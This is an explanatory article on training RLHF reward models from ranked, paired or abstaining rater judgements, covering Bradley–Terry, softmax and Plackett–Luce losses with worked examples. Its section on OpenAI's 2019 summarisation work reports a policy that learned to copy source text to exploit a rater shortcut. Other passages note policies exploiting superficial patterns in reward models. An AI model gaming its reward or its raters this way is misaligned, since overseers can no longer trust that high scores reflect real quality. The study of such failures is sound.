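# Training reward models from ranked candidate responses, including an option to abstain

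## What a reward model is and what a rater can say

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's reply and returns one number, the reply's score. Developers train it on people's judgements about which replies are better. It then scores replies in place of those people, who could not read the millions that a training run can produce. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method AI companies used to turn raw language models into chat assistants.

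The judgements are mostly comparisons, in which a person reads two or more replies to the same prompt and picks the best. Sometimes there is no good pick, because the replies are equally good, they are all bad, or the person doesn't know which is best. What the score means depends on whether the data collection allows for these cases and how the training handles them.

### From a prompt to a score

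Suppose a language model, called the *policy* in this setting, is given the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." It writes several replies, called *candidates*, which differ because each word is chosen partly at random. A *rater*, either a person or another AI model, reads them and records which is best. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of the method on text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters four candidates at a time, because a rater who has already read and understood the prompt can compare four with little extra effort. Learning from a choice among four requires a softmax loss over all the candidates, but two candidates are enough to show the idea.

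The reward model is a language model with a different final layer. In an ordinary language model, the final layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word. Developers replace that layer with a much smaller one that produces a score. In the usual design, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the new layer takes the vector of numbers the network has computed by the last token of the reply, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results to get the score. Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model from the same 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 they used as their starting policy, with random weights in the new layer. Reward models now range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), and the larger ones generally perform better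 on unfamiliar text.

Developers use the finished score in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Ziegler and colleagues did not use the bare score $r(x,y)$ of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. They trained on

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

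where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\rho$ is the model it started from and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the score is still reliable.

The other use, *best-of-N*, does not change the policy. It samples N replies at inference time and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, while reinforcement learning is also affected by the size of the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every reply correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, yet can train a worse policy than a less accurate reward model.

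### The Bradley–Terry formula

Scores have to connect somehow to the raters' choices. The standard link is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

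Suppose reply A explains that air scatters blue light more than red, and reply B tells the child that the sky reflects the sea. The reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that roughly 82 raters in 100 would pick A. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50 in 100.

Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the recorded comparisons. The loss is about 0.20 if the rater picks A and about 1.70 if the rater picks B. Each comparison pushes the chosen reply's score up and the rejected one's down, and the push is small when the model had already given that choice a high probability. The gradient on each score is equal in size to the probability the model had given to the opposite result, which is 0.18 if the rater picks A and 0.82 if the rater picks B.

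The formula doesn't require people to have such numbers in their heads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, and describes the training as logistic regression on differences between rewards. One known weakness of the approximation is that it predicts almost no mistakes on easy comparisons, where people still make some. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the formula to short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and found it helpful to assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Under this assumption, the predicted probability never exceeds 95%, however large the difference between rewards.

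### Why "better" never implies "good enough"

Now add 10 to both scores. A has 12.0 and B has 10.5, the gap is still 1.5, and the prediction is still 82%. Subtract 10 from the original scores and A has −8.0, B has −9.5, and again nothing changes. In general

$$\sigma\big((r_A + c) - (r_B + c)\big) = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

The constant $c$ can be different for every prompt, because raters only compare replies to the same prompt. No number of these comparisons can determine $c$, so the scale's *zero point*, the score from which the others would be measured, stays undetermined.

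In Lambert's sample code, for example, the final layer includes a bias, a constant that it adds to every score. The bias cancels out of every difference between scores, so the comparisons never change its initial value.

A score of 2.0 therefore doesn't show whether a reply is good. The claim that the sky reflects the sea could score the same 1.5 points above the claim that someone painted it, and would then enter the data as the "chosen" reply. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) makes this its central criticism of pairwise data. Researchers often treat the winner as desirable when the comparison shows only that it is better than its alternative, and best-of-N may return the least bad of several poor replies.

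Shifting the rewards does not show whether a reply is good. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero because the data did not determine where zero should be, and Ziegler and colleagues did the same in 2019. In the 2019 work, zero is therefore the average score of the starting model's replies across all prompts, and those replies could be excellent or dreadful.

This doesn't affect either of the standard uses. Best-of-N compares candidates within one prompt, so the constant cancels. In reinforcement learning, adding a constant for each prompt changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The missing zero matters when someone wants a cut-off score below which the system should not answer. Rho and Lee let raters reject every candidate and fix the score of that outside option at zero, which provides the cut-off.

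### Why raters compare instead of grading

An absolute grade such as "3 out of 10" gives a level as well as an order, but the early RLHF teams preferred comparisons because the grades they got were unreliable. Christiano and colleagues found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". Ziegler and colleagues report in a footnote that people asked for an absolute number struggled to make fine distinctions consistently, and that in synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores.

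This evidence is weaker than its influence suggests. Both reports describe experience and give no figure for how inconsistent the grades were, and the two teams overlapped. Christiano and colleagues ran a related experiment in which a program that knew the true reward replaced the human. On the robotics tasks, fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to the true totals, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better. The experiment helps show which kind of label is easier to fit, but it doesn't measure how consistent people's judgments are.

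Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers on the 2019 project made four-way picks themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46% on summaries. Many of the candidates were similar, and the interface required raters to pick one of the four, so some of the disagreement presumably comes from raters picking at random when they had no preference.

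### Five things that can pass for abstention

Other interfaces don't require the rater to pick a winner. In the 2017 video experiments, a rater could prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or call them impossible to compare. A widely used prompt for AI judges, which Lambert reprints from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, lets the judge choose either assistant or declare a tie. The dataset HelpSteer2-Preference includes the label "Neither response is valid". These options are not interchangeable, and people also use "abstain" for two events in which no rater declines anything.

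| Event | Who declines | In the sky example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tie | The rater | Both replies explain scattering equally well |
| All bad | The rater | One reply blames the sea, the other blames paint |
| Cannot judge | The rater | The replies are in a language the rater does not read |
| Withheld answer | The system around the policy | Every candidate scores below a cut-off, so the user gets none of them |
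| Abstaining reply | The policy | The text of one candidate is "I don't know" |

A tie indicates that two scores are close, but not whether they are high or low, since two very bad replies can tie. An all-bad label places the candidates below some standard but leaves the gap between their scores open, because the rater may still find one less bad than the other. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together in the Bradley–Terry loss. Treating an all-bad label this way would erase a real difference in quality without lowering the scores overall.

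A cannot-judge label may carry no information about the replies, since the rater may lack the knowledge to judge them or the time to check a long answer. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) works out a less obvious reason in a formal model of how people judge decision rules. One person can hold several priorities, each with real authority, that conflict, and a forced comparison can then distort the answer. Some priorities, such as equal treatment, also do not fit into a single comparison, because what they require in one case can depend on what happens in others. Applied to chat replies, this means that a rater who wants an assistant to treat two political parties alike cannot tell whether it does from a pair of replies about one of them.

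An interface with a single "no preference" button records all of these cases the same way. If the trainer treats every press as a tie, the scores of a correct and an incorrect program will move closer together whenever a rater presses the button because they cannot read code.

Withholding an answer happens later, when the reward model is in use and no rater is present. Rho and Lee give the example of a customer-service chatbot that passes a query to a human agent when none of its candidate responses is good enough. This requires a cut-off score, which is a problem because the reward model's scores have no zero point.

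An abstaining reply, by contrast, is an ordinary candidate. It gets a score and can rank above or below other replies. A rater who ranks "I don't know" above a confident falsehood has expressed a preference, and sometimes that preference is plainly right. For example, *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) uses tasks that can't be answered from the supplied evidence, so an honest reply has to say so. It tests whether automatically written grading criteria reward dishonest answers instead.

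### Scalar reward models in 2025 and 2026

A *scalar* reward model returns only a number, and developers now have serious alternatives to it. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, they can reward correctness directly. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the growing use of rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses each criterion, and the results are combined into one reward. AI judges of this kind are *generative* reward models: they give their verdict as text, often after writing out their reasons.

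Some large developers have already switched. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, states that the model was trained without scalar reward models. Rules and test cases cover tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the policy itself acts as a generative judge, using rubrics and only a small set of human annotations. Nvidia also trained a generative judge, and its report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites findings that such judges generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder for a policy to exploit. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2 and Qwen3, though often with little documentation.

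*GLM-5* (2026) describes a system that still uses trained "outcome reward models" alongside rules and generative judges. The outcome models give steady signals and train efficiently, but a policy can more easily learn to exploit superficial patterns in them. The generative judges resist this better but are noisier. Lambert writes that generative judges tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

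These claims may be compatible, since a judge can be more accurate on a fixed benchmark yet less useful in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared generative judges of creative writing that reason first with ones that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached the higher peak rating. The result does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method and the ratings came from another learned model that was also answer-only. The comparison did not include a scalar model.

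Judges that write text still have to compare candidates, and they too can fail to decide. Raychev and colleagues had the judge read each pair of replies in both orders. When the two verdicts cancelled out, which is in effect a cannot-judge label, they dropped the pair from the policy's training.

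## Picking the best of several replies: the softmax loss

The Bradley–Terry formula covers a choice between two replies. A rater who sees four can make four different picks, so the trainer needs four probabilities that add up to one. The *softmax* function supplies them. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that candidate $i$ out of $K$ gets

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

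If the rater picks candidate $b$, the loss is $-\log p_b$, the *softmax choice loss*. It is close to zero when the reward model gives $b$ a probability near one. A model that scores four candidates equally has a loss of $\log 4$, about 1.39, whichever one the rater picks. The loss is higher than that when the model gives nearly all the probability to a different candidate.

Developers still collect data in this form. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe preference datasets as people's picks from sets of usually four or fewer candidates. They also released their own dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

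### Why a softmax

Many formulas can turn four scores into four probabilities. The softmax has the advantage that it follows from an explicit account of how a person chooses, which economists developed for decisions such as how to travel across town. Rho and Lee apply the same account to a rater choosing from a set of sampled replies.

Suppose each candidate has an *appeal* to the rater, equal to its score plus some noise:

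$$U_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The noise covers everything that affects the pick but isn't in the score, such as this rater's tastes or a sentence they skimmed. The rater picks the candidate with the highest appeal. We also assume that the noise terms are independent and that each follows a *Gumbel distribution*, for which the probability of a value below $z$ is $\exp(-e^{-z})$. Its density is a bell curve that peaks at zero and has a longer upper tail. Notes on choice models from EPFL give its mean as about 0.58 and its variance as $\pi^2/6$, so its standard deviation is about 1.28.

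To find the probability that candidate $i$ wins, first fix its noise at some value $z$. Candidate $j$ loses to it if $r_j + \varepsilon_j < r_i + z$, which happens with probability $\exp(-e^{-(r_i - r_j + z)})$. Because the noise terms are independent, the probability that all the others lose is the product of these factors. Averaging over $z$, using the Gumbel density $e^{-z}\exp(-e^{-z})$, gives

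$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\Big(-e^{-z}\sum_{j \ne i} e^{r_j - r_i}\Big)\exp(-e^{-z})\,e^{-z}\,dz.$$

Now substitute $t = e^{-z}$. The two exponentials merge into one, with a sum that includes candidate $i$ itself:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int_0^\infty \exp\Big(-t\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j - r_i}\Big)\,dt = \frac{1}{\sum_{j} e^{r_j - r_i}} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives this proof and credits the result to Daniel McFadden. Machine-learning researchers call it the Gumbel-max trick and mostly use it to draw random samples from a softmax. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) describes the procedure, which adds Gumbel noise to each score and takes the highest. The same code can simulate a rater.

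With two candidates, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Dividing the top and bottom of $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})$ by $e^{r_A}$ gives $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, which is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. The noise gives the same formula, because A wins when $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ is less than $r_A - r_B$, and the difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is $\sigma$.

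A trainer who uses the softmax loss accepts the Gumbel assumption, knowingly or not, even though the formula can be derived without it. The textbook chapter *Logit* (2009) recounts that Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 without any noise, by assuming that the odds between two options do not depend on which others are on offer. In 1974, McFadden proved that choice probabilities of this form imply Gumbel noise. *Linear Model and Extensions* calls the assumption "very strong" and adds that the alternatives lead to much more complicated formulas. For language models, the least realistic part is probably that the noise is independent between candidates, since a rater will like or dislike two candidates together if they say nearly the same thing.

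The noise also sets the scale of the reward model's scores. Its standard deviation is fixed at 1.28, so a one-point gap between two replies is less than one standard deviation of the noise on a single candidate. If the raters become twice as noisy while the replies stay the same, the fitted gaps between scores shrink by half.

### What one pick does to the scores

Suppose there are four replies to the prompt about the blue sky. Reply A explains scattering in words a child knows. Reply B is correct but relies on the word "wavelength". Reply C says only that the air makes the sky blue, and reply D wrongly says that the sea does. Suppose also that the reward model currently scores them 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 1.65, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 5.73. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of about 0.47, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.06.

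If the rater picks A, the loss is $-\log 0.474$, or 0.75. If the rater picks D it is 2.75. The two losses differ by exactly 2, the gap between the scores of A and D, because the loss is just the log of the total minus the score of the chosen reply:

$$L = \log\sum_j e^{r_j} - r_b.$$

In this form, the derivative of the first term with respect to $r_i$ is $p_i$, and the derivative of the second term is −1 for the chosen reply and 0 for the others. The gradient is therefore $p_b - 1$ for the chosen reply and $p_i$ for each of the rest.

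| Candidate | Score | Choice probability | Gradient if the rater picks A | Gradient if the rater picks D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.47 | −0.53 | +0.47 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.29 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0.17 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| D | −1 | 0.06 | +0.06 | −0.94 |

Training moves against the gradient, so a negative entry means the score rises. Suppose one update could change the scores directly by these amounts. After a pick of A, the scores become 1.53, 0.21, −0.17 and −1.06, and A's probability rises from 47% to 66%. After a pick of D, they become 0.53, 0.21, −0.17 and −0.06. D's probability rises from 6% to 20%, overtaking C's after a single label. C's probability also rises slightly, from 17.4% to 17.8%, even though its score fell, because the scores of A and B fell further.

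Each column of gradients adds up to zero because the loss does not determine the zero point of the scores. An update that follows these gradients raises one score by as much as it lowers the other three combined, so the average of the four stays the same.

A real update changes the scores by changing the network's weights. In the final layer, it adds the features of the chosen reply to the weights and subtracts the average features of all the replies, weighted by their predicted probabilities. *Linear Model and Extensions* derives this result for choice models in general. Any feature with the same value in all four replies cancels out, so if mentioning the sky is a feature and all four replies do it equally, the update leaves the weight on that feature unchanged.

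The pushes on the scores average out to zero when the predicted probabilities match how often raters choose each reply. If many raters saw these four replies and chose them in the proportions 47, 29, 17 and 6, the scores would already be right. But a set usually gets only one label, and a single pick has no best-fitting scores, because the loss keeps falling as the chosen reply's score rises relative to the others. A large network that sees the same sets repeatedly can keep widening those gaps by memorising individual replies.

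This is a good reason to stop early. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train for one *epoch*, or one pass through the data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on pairs. Its developers tried training for longer but got their best results from one epoch.

A trainer could also break the pick of A into three Bradley–Terry comparisons, in which A beats B, C and D. The scores above give these wins probabilities of 0.62, 0.73 and 0.88. Their product is 0.40, well below the softmax's 0.47. Multiplying them is wrong because the three wins are not independent. If A beat B, this rater probably liked A more than its score suggests, so A is also more likely to beat C and D. The softmax accounts for this because the same noise in A's score applies to all three comparisons.

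### OpenAI's four-way picks in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used this loss to fit their reward model to raters' choices of the best of four replies. An earlier version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently from one another, many scores bunched at values such as 7 and 8, and raters adjusted their standards as the policy changed.

The loss as printed in the paper lacks its minus sign. It is the average of $\log p_b$, and minimising it as printed would train the reward model to give the raters' picks the lowest possible probability. Rho and Lee maximise a log of the same kind, which is equivalent to minimising the loss with the minus sign restored. The missing sign is only a typo, but the team did once run code with a sign error. A bug flipped both the reward and the penalty for straying from the starting model, so the policy was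 trained towards the lowest scores while still writing fluent English. Raters had been instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

The reward model trained for one epoch to avoid overfitting. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reconstructs further details from the original code. The final layer's starting weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the length of the internal vector, and the bias starts at zero. The learning rate falls to zero over the epoch.

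Before and after this training, the code rescales the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It samples replies from the starting language model, measures the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of their scores, and replaces every score $r$ with $(r - \mu)/s$. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the choice probabilities, but dividing by $s$ does. If $s$ is 2, a gap of 1.5 becomes 0.75, and the better reply's predicted chance of winning falls from 82% to 68%. After the final rescaling, the scores still rank the replies in the same order, but a user has to undo the division to recover the fitted model's probabilities. Rescaling gives reinforcement learning a predictable reward scale, which matters because doubling every score would have the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty $\beta$.

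OpenAI hired its raters through the data company Scale AI, and the paper is inconsistent about how often they agreed. In the body, the researchers and the hired raters agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. The appendix gives those same figures for agreement between hired raters, and gives 44% and 38% for agreement between a researcher and a hired rater. The appendix is probably correct, since it describes the sampling and includes margins of error. In both versions, agreement involving hired raters was lower than agreement among the researchers.

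Low agreement between raters is compatible with the softmax model, which predicts an agreement rate for any set of scores. Two raters agree when they pick the same reply, so the predicted rate is the sum of the squared probabilities. For the four replies about the sky, it is 34%. Doubling all the scores raises it to 50%, and tripling them raises it to 65%. Agreement of 38% to 46% therefore suggests that the gaps between candidates' scores were typically somewhat wider than in the example. Labels from the researchers alone would have produced larger gaps for the same texts. These comparisons are rough because the measured rates average over many prompts, some with an obvious winner and some without.

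Noisy labels were enough for simple tasks. In two of the four experiments, the policy continued a passage from a book, and raters picked the most positive or most vividly descriptive continuation. With 5,000 picks, the policy beat the original model in 88% of comparisons on sentiment and 86% on descriptiveness, according to the majority of three raters. The sentiment policy also won 77% of comparisons against a policy trained on an existing classifier of positive reviews. Using 20,000 labels instead of 5,000 made almost no difference. The policy trained on 5,000 won 48% of the comparisons between the two on sentiment and 47% on descriptiveness.

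Part of the explanation may be that GPT-2 had already learned to represent sentiment during its original training, so the picks only had to identify which of its features mattered. The researchers suggest something close to this. They also ran a test in which a program replaced the rater and always picked the continuation that a sentiment classifier scored highest. In that test, a smaller model needed 20,000 to 60,000 picks to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. This is a stricter target than beating an untrained model, so the two figures do not conflict.

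### How shortcuts taught the model to copy

The other two experiments were on summarizing Reddit posts and news articles, with up to 60,000 picks each. Raters preferred the policy's summaries to the original model's 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 91% on news. They even preferred the policy's summaries to ones written by people, 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news.

A much simpler method, taking the first three sentences of the text with no model involved, beat the human-written summaries 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% on news articles. It also beat the trained policy 55% and 60% of the time. The policy had learned to do something similar. It copied 71% of its summary sentences whole from the source on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

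Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. Raters had instructions to penalise false statements but none against copying, and a sentence lifted from an article is usually still true. When the researchers checked 30 of each model's summaries per dataset, 26 of the copying policy's were accurate on Reddit posts and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. If this explanation is right, the reward model learned roughly what the raters had been asked to reward.

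But this doesn't explain why raters preferred copied text to summaries by people. The second explanation is that some raters were checking for copying. Comparing four summaries with a long article takes time, while a rater can quickly see whether a sentence also appears in the source. The team was collecting labels while the policy trained, which made quality control harder, and they didn't catch the habit. The paper doesn't directly measure how many raters worked this way.

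The loss makes a modest number of them sufficient. Imagine that each set of four contains one copied summary and that the candidates are otherwise equal. Suppose one rater in five always picks the copy, and the other four pick without regard to copying. The copy then wins 20% of the time through the shortcut and another 20% by chance, for a total of 40%. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 40%, which requires

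$$\frac{e^{w}}{e^{w}+3} = 0.4, \qquad w = \log 2 \approx 0.69,$$

where $w$ is the extra score for copying. Four-fifths of the raters have no preference for copied text, and the reward model still gives every copied summary a bonus of 0.69. Reinforcement learning then collects the bonus on every reply it can. A bias in a minority of the labels becomes a habit in nearly all the output.

More labels of the same kind would only have made the estimate of the bonus more precise. The evaluation could not have exposed the problem by itself either, because raters hired from the same source judged the final summaries under the same instructions. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" for that reason. Understanding the high win rates required comparisons with the first three sentences and counts of copied text.

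The policy copied selectively. On Reddit posts overall, 28% of its summaries began with the first three words of the post, but this fell to 0.2% for posts that opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". The original model also skipped greetings, so the policy may not have learned this from the raters. The evidence cannot show that the reward model rewarded anything beyond copying.

### What the pick leaves out about the losers

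When the rater picks A, the label records that A beat B, C and D, but not how B compares with D. The label is the same whether the rater thought B or D was a close second.

The loss still lowers the scores of the three losing replies, by amounts that depend on the reward model's own predictions. In the example, the score of B, the correct explanation that uses the word "wavelength", falls by 0.29, while the score of D, the false one about the sea, falls by 0.06. B's score falls almost five times as much because the model had scored B higher than D. If the model has the losers in the wrong order, this pick cannot correct the order directly. The correction has to come from other sets, in which replies resembling B win more often than replies resembling D. This usually works with enough varied sets, but it depends on the network detecting the resemblance.

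As with pairs, the label also doesn't show whether any of the candidates was good enough to send to a user. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* notes that with Gumbel noise, the highest noisy value is statistically independent of which option attains it. Under this model, a rater who picks the weak reply D is therefore, on average, exactly as pleased with it as one who picks A is with A. Once the scores are known, learning which reply the rater picked gives no further information about whether the rater was satisfied.

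The softmax loss also makes no use of raters' reasons for their choices, though other training methods can. Ziegler and colleagues found that raters often had to choose among summaries that each had some defect, such as one that was inaccurate and another that was incomplete, and that even conscientious raters weighed these defects differently. They suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, since two raters who disagree about the worst problem may still agree that each has found a real one. Zhang and colleagues collected similar data, with the rater explaining the choice in writing in 44% of their annotations.

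Four candidate replies can be ranked in 24 orders. Picking the best one rules out 18 of them, and the remaining six differ only in how they rank the other three replies. A rater who has already read all four could often rank those three as well, with a few more decisions.

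## Learning from full rankings

If a rater who has picked the best of four replies goes on to pick the best of the other three, and then the better of the last two, the result is a full ranking. In 1975 R. L. Plackett published a formula that treats a ranking in just this way, as a series of softmax choices from a shrinking set. Each step uses Luce's rule for a single choice, so the formula has the name *Plackett–Luce model*. For replies $y_1$ to $y_K$, listed from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

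$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

The product stops at $K-1$ because no other replies are left to compare with the last one. With two replies, the product has one factor and the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the rater ranks the four replies about the blue sky, which have scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, in the order A, B, C, D.

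| Pick | Replies still available | Probability | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A, B, C, D | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| B | B, C, D | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| C | C, D | 0.73 | 0.31 |

The three probabilities multiply to about 0.19, and the losses add up to 1.66. A model that scored all four replies equally would give each of the 24 possible orders a probability of 0.04.

This also holds if the rater sorts the replies by appeal instead of making three separate decisions. Each reply has a single noisy appeal, with independent Gumbel noise as before. The value of the highest appeal in a set is independent of which reply has it, so learning that B, C and D all fall below A doesn't change the odds of which of the three ranks highest. The second pick is therefore an ordinary softmax choice among them, and the same argument applies to the third pick.

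The later picks show how the responses not picked first rank against each other. Training on the pick of A alone lowers B's score more than D's. Training on the full ranking adds the gradients of all three picks, which raises B's score by 0.17 and lowers D's by 0.46.

The zero point remains undetermined, because adding a constant to every score leaves the Plackett–Luce probabilities unchanged, as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes.

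### Splitting a ranking into pairs

The alternative is to treat the ranking as a list of pairwise results and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each. For example, the order A, B, C, D implies six pairwise results.

| Implied result | Probability | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A beats B | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| A beats C | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| A beats D | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| B beats C | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| B beats D | 0.82 | 0.20 |
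| C beats D | 0.73 | 0.31 |

The losses add up to 1.90, or 0.32 per pair. The six probabilities multiply to 0.15, less than the 0.19 the Plackett–Luce model assigns to the same ranking.

As with a single pick, the product wrongly treats the results as independent. Six comparisons can come out in 64 ways, and only 24 of these match a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. At these scores, the product formula puts 43% of its probability on cycles, which a rater who sorts replies cannot produce.

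If rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, then any two replies in them follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so each of the six terms in the pair loss is correct on its own. The loss is wrong only in treating the terms as independent, which is less damaging than it looks.

### How InstructGPT batched its pairs

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used the pair loss. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe asking raters to rank four to nine replies to each prompt, to collect comparisons faster. Four replies give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The training set had about 33,000 prompts and roughly ten times as many pairs.

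At first the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, treating each as if it came from a separate rater and prompt. The reward model overfitted within one epoch. In a ranking of nine replies, each reply appears in eight pairs, so shuffling makes the model update on the same text eight times per epoch. These models already tended to overfit when trained for two epochs.

The solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together and average their losses:

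$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i \succ j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where the sum covers every pair in which the rater placed $i$ above $j$. The network now scores each reply once and makes one update from all the comparisons. This is also much cheaper, since scoring 36 separate pairs would mean processing each of the nine replies eight times. Averaging keeps a prompt with nine replies from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

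Ouyang and colleagues report "much improved validation accuracy" from this change but don't give the figures. Reward models trained this way predicted the preferences of the raters who supplied their training labels 72.4% of the time, and those of raters whose labels they hadn't seen 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a different loss had little room to improve accuracy on these labels.

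The interface encouraged ties between replies of similar quality. For the final evaluations, the written instructions also covered pairs of replies that were equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. If a rater could not tell which was more likely to hurt a user, the two counted as tied. When training the reward model, the team dropped tied pairs, so judging two replies equal had no direct effect on their scores.

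The team set the zero point by hand. Before reinforcement learning, they shifted the scores so that replies written by their raters averaged zero.

### What splitting costs in theory

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse both ways of fitting a ranking. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. For a language model, this amounts to freezing the network and training only its final layer. They also assume that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly and that the number of replies in a set stays small.

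Under these assumptions, both losses recover the true weights as the number of rankings $n$ grows. The error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features. When $n$ is large, the joint Plackett–Luce loss is more *efficient*, meaning that it needs fewer rankings to reach the same precision. It is the maximum-likelihood method for this model, and the pair loss has a larger variance because it doesn't correctly model how the pairs depend on one another.

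For a finite number of rankings, however, the joint loss has the weaker guarantee. Its error bound contains a factor that grows with the square of the number of replies, which the bound for the pair loss does not. Zhu and colleagues think their proof for the joint loss is probably loose, and their simulation supports this. With three random features and between 10 and 500 rankings, the joint loss had the smaller error, and the difference was larger with nine replies per ranking than with four.

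The theorem doesn't give the size of the saving, but it is easy to work out in the simplest case, where all the candidates are equally good and each has its own score to estimate. A full ranking of $K$ candidates then carries as much statistical information as $2(K - H_K)$ separate comparisons of random pairs, where $H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$. The last column below gives the extra rankings that the pair loss needs to match the precision of the joint loss.

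| Replies ranked | Implied pairs | Equivalent separate comparisons | Extra rankings needed by the pair loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 9% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 14% |

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine carry about as much information as 12 independent comparisons, so InstructGPT's shuffled pairs overstated the amount of data roughly threefold for rankings of that size. The table also suggests that the choice of loss matters less than collecting full rankings. With four equally good replies, the full ranking carries about 2.6 times as much information as the first pick alone, while replacing the pair loss with the joint loss reduces the number of labels needed by about 6%.

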